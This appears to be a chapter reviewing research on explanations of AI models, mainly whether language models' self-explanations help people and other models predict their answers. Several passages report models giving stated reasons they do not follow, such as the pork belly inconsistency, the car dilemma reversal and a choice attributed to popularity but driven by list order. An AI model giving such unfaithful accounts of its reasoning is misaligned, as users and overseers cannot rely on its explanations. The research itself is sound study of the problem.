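Some systems let people correct a model but not see how it responds to other inputs. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on how the chance to give such feedback affects people's reactions to explanations.

Smith-Renner and colleagues had participants review 20 emails that a naive Bayes model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some could not give feedback, some could confirm or correct the category, and some could suggest three words for the model to use. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it after the last email, but the model never changed during the study. Any effect on people's attitudes therefore came from being asked for feedback, not from seeing it work.

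The first experiment had 178 participants and used a model that was only 76.5% accurate because it had learned from just 16 emails. People who saw explanations were more frustrated and trusted the model less than those who didn't. Being able to give feedback had the opposite effects. Smith-Renner and colleagues conclude that the worst combination was an explanation without a chance to give feedback, which follows from adding the two effects together. They had also expected explanations to be especially frustrating for people who could not give feedback, but the data did not significantly support this.

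In the second experiment, 180 people used a model that was 94.4% accurate. Explanations no longer affected frustration, and people who saw them felt they understood the model better. Much of the frustration in the first experiment was probably a reaction to the model's poor choice of words, since participants who saw explanations often complained about the highlighted words. That would be a sensible response to a faithful explanation of a bad model, so users may be frustrated even when a system has informed them well.

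After the first experiment, the researchers applied each person's feedback to the less accurate model. Suggested words raised its average accuracy to 86.2%, and corrected categories raised it to 83.6%. The suggestions worked better than in Stumpf and colleagues' email study, where building people's advice into the model made it less accurate. People who had seen explanations gave no better feedback than people who hadn't, with the resulting accuracy differing by less than 0.2 percentage points. This may be because anyone who knows the two sports can suggest good words without knowing what the model currently does.

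Neither experiment measured how well people had learned the model's decision rule, but the first revealed a misconception that could affect such a measurement. After the 20 emails, participants saw an email that the model had sorted wrongly and predicted how the model would sort it now. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% expected the model to sort it correctly. One explained that the model "would take what it did wrong, learn from it". Only 13% recognized that the model had nothing to learn from.

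People with this belief could remember the model's output and know which words caused it, yet predict a different output the next time. They would then fail a forward simulation test even though they understood the explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that such expectations may be one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Letting people edit the input could correct the misconception quickly, because anyone who entered the same email again would get the same wrong answer.

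## Tests with the explanations that language models give of themselves

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, which researchers call a self-explanation. The bank's linear model used its weights in every score, so anyone who knew the weights could calculate the next score. A self-explanation, however, is more text from the same model, and the model may not follow it when it answers another question. Readers also have to find a general criterion in the prose, decide whether a new question falls under it, and assume that the model will apply it.

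Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give an example from the now outdated GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it wasn't. The explanation made sense and was accurate about Morocco, but the model did not apply the same criterion to the next question.

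People in these tests see one fixed answer and one fixed explanation, so they can only inspect. A chatbot user could ask about pork belly, but a single reply may not be conclusive because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, models can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Users also can't ask every question in advance, so they still have to rely on predictions.

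Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions and paid online workers to infer a model's answers to them from its explanations. The workers could also decide that an explanation did not settle a question. On general-knowledge questions, the workers judged about 59% of the follow-ups to be settled, and for those their inferences matched the model's answers 77% to 84% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how well the workers would have done from the first answer alone. Chen and colleagues also told the workers to judge what the explanation logically implied, which may not be how people normally read one.

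Explanations that people rated as more factually correct and coherent did not predict the model's other answers any better. The correlation was about 0.02, although the raters agreed moderately well (0.38).

### Seven kinds of follow-up question

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. They asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, to predict the answers of a "robot", which was GPT-4. In the first phase, participants saw a yes-or-no question, the robot's answer and a follow-up question. They rated their confidence, predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up and wrote down their reasons. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation of its first answer. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning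 that GPT-4 wrote before answering (a chain of thought), and others were justifications it wrote afterwards.

Hong and Roth produced the follow-up questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set, and were told to ask questions whose answers they could confidently guess from the robot's first answer. The other four methods each made a particular kind of change to the original question. The table shows how many of 100 predictions people got right for each kind.

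| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | – | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | – | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | – | 58 | 58 |
| Different condition | "If there were no king of France but a president instead" | 36 | 40 |
| Added facts | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger" | 76 | 82 |
| Related term | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76 | 80 |
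| Different quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82 | 84 |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more right answers out of 700. Hong and Roth report no significance test. Even if we treat every answer as independent, a gain of 15 would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions changed between phases. Explanations always came second, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, so some of the gain could also come from practice.

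The explanations barely improved people's predictions but raised their confidence considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The instructions may have contributed to the rise in confidence, because they described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when it was about the first question.

People did worse than a coin toss on questions that changed a condition. The model changed its answer on about 53% of the full set of these questions, so people would probably have done better by always predicting a change or by never predicting one.

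### A usable criterion and a missing one

In one case where the explanation helped, it mentioned a US program that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. Readers could use the eligibility requirement to answer a follow-up about how many students are guaranteed lunch. One participant reasoned that the program serves only students who qualify, "So few students are guaranteed lunch at school in the US." But the part of the explanation the participant cited did not include the number of eligible students, so the participant had to assume that few qualify.

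Another explanation, about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800, included the phrase "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed one of the conditions in a way the explanation did not cover, so the participant could not tell whether the robot would still answer that the purchase was possible. An explanation of one answer often does not cover other cases, just as the bank's anchor rule did not cover richer applicants.

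An explanation can also mention the relevant condition without making clear how much it matters. In one example, the model answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace bowling pins because they have a different purpose, shape and weight, and the game would probably damage them. In the follow-up question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the pins in size, shape and weight. Readers who think shape and weight were the main problem will predict that the model now says yes, while those who think purpose or damage would be enough to rule the Oscars out will predict no. The explanation lists the objections but doesn't show which ones would have to be removed for the model to change its answer.

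Explanations made little difference when people already expected the model to repeat its answer, as with a question about harbor seals at the National Zoo in Washington. They could also mislead people who had been right. One participant read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comparison as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer.

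The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their results, so they don't show how common each kind of reasoning was. The instructions included sample reasons, such as expecting the same answer under similar conditions, and encouraged participants to quote the explanation, so they may have written down the kind of reasoning they had been shown.

### Why machine readers seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth also had two language models predict the answers. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, the weaker model, by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose. The table shows GPT-4.1's results with GPT-4's chains of thought, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up.

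| GPT-4.1 as reader | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 64% | 81% |
| Correct, counting refusals as wrong | 54% | 70% |
| Correct among those it answered | 84% | 86% |

Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 answering more questions. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would have risen from about 72% to 79%, a gain of 7 points instead of 16. That is still more than people gained, but these averages cover a much larger set of questions than people saw.

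On the questions that both people and machines answered, GPT-3.5 matched people's predictions about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 57%. Random yes-or-no answers would match them about half the time. Chen and colleagues found much closer agreement in 2023, when GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Their task was narrower, and judging what an explanation implied probably left less room to disagree than predicting what a model would do.

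Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The readers were five language models, not people. The 7,000 pairs of cases covered tasks such as diagnosing heart disease and choosing whom a car should hit. In most tasks, both cases in a pair came from real data and differed in at most two features. Self-explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained.

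To compare models that were already easy to predict with ones that were not, Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the explanations have provided a third of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because no one can perfectly predict a model that gives inconsistent answers. For Qwen3-32B, a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored about 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations.

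Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers who saw them made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. As in the pork belly example, the principle was easy to apply, but the model did not follow it.

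Readers kept roughly nine tenths of the normalized gain when the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models know something about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. But most of the benefit seems to come from reading a good argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

### Important sentences and the model's own reasoning

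*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small open models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. To produce the attributions, the researchers altered parts of the input, measured how the answer changed, and inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template. The table shows how much each explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer, across the three models.

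| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The model's reasoning helped most, but the justifications it gave afterwards helped less than a single copied sentence. Rewording the attributions made them much less useful, though more fluent. Isolated words did not help, at least not this reader, although many of the explanations tested on people are lists of words.

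The reasoning may have helped partly by giving the reader more information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by about 18. In one case, GPT-5-mini predicted without the reasoning that the model would give a founding date for an Office of Eastern Medicine. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an eastern one, which almost stated the answer to the follow-up question. With the reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

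More information about the passage could also mislead the reader. In another case, the model's explanation was that El Temür had supposedly poisoned Kusala. The follow-up asked who was thought to have killed a different man, Tugh Temür. Before seeing the explanation, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would answer "El Temür". After seeing it, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would give no answer, which seems a sensible reading but was wrong.

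### Trained explanations and stronger readers

Researchers can also train a model to give better explanations. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behavior in a language model and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the code did not produce.

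Karvonen and colleagues trained two other models on tens of thousands of such investigations to explain their own behavior. Five language models of different strengths then predicted whether a particular edit would change that behavior, given either the conversation alone or the conversation with a self-explanation. Explanations from the models without this training did not improve the predictions. Explanations from the trained models improved the predictions of the weaker models and worsened those of the stronger ones.

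The trained models confidently named specific edits but were often wrong. Following a wrong explanation lowered accuracy more for strong readers than for weak ones, because strong readers could already predict well from the conversation. The result for untrained models also differs from that of Mayne and colleagues, who found a benefit for all 18 models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, because theirs involved mistakes and odd behavior in open-ended conversations rather than ordinary classifications.

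Their data include another stated reason that would mislead a reader. A model had to choose two shows from a list of 14. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses and cited its popularity in its reasoning. When the show was last, the model chose it in only 4. Someone who believed the stated reason would have expected the order to make little difference.

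### Predicting without the explanation

Machine readers can also predict a model's outputs by solving the task themselves. In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* with models that sorted texts into categories, such as professions or emotions. They gave language models a description of the task and the category names, but no examples or explanations. On several datasets, these readers still predicted more than 70% of the outputs.

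The model being predicted was wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader could score 50% by always giving the true category. To reach 70%, a reader had to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Balancing right and wrong outputs did not fully solve this problem in Hase and Bansal's experiment with people either.

Adding explanations helped three of the four readers only slightly, and the pattern reversed for the fourth. Telling a reader to imitate the model generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues suspect that readers mostly solved the task themselves, but do not conclude that the explanations went unused. The readers were fairly small and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently. The prose explanations also came from a separate language model, so the study did not directly test self-explanations.

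Replacing category names with labels such as "Class_0" makes the task harder to solve directly but creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that linked each label to its category, such as "Class_0" to "surgeon". It outperformed every real explanation of the same type, even though it contained nothing about how the model reached its decisions.

### Language models in place of participants

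The readers in these experiments only had to predict another model's outputs, but some researchers ask a language model to respond as a human participant would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison covering 156 studies, in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. That would be a serious problem in research on explanations, where experiments with people often find no detectable benefit.

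Results also depend on which language model replaces the participants. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which used ratings of news headlines, some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o could not accurately simulate the behavior of their 30 participants. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that a model's answers can change with the persona it is given, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Rawshan and colleagues' simulated readers also had problems, but the researchers had at least fitted them to people's answers and compared the two.

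Of the experiments described here, only the 2023 and January 2026 studies had human readers, and only the January study compared people's predictions with and without explanations. The direct evidence that self-explanations help people predict better is therefore about 15 extra correct predictions out of 700. The larger gains, the comparison with feature attributions and the effects of training all come from experiments with machine readers.

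A machine reader's success can show that an explanation contains useful information, provided that the reader could not have solved the task alone and the explanation does not give away the answer. It can't show that a person would notice that information, remember it or apply it to the right question, or whether the explanation would help or harm people on average. In the August experiment, the same explanations helped some machine readers and harmed others, and nobody has tested whether people would respond more like the weak readers or the strong ones.
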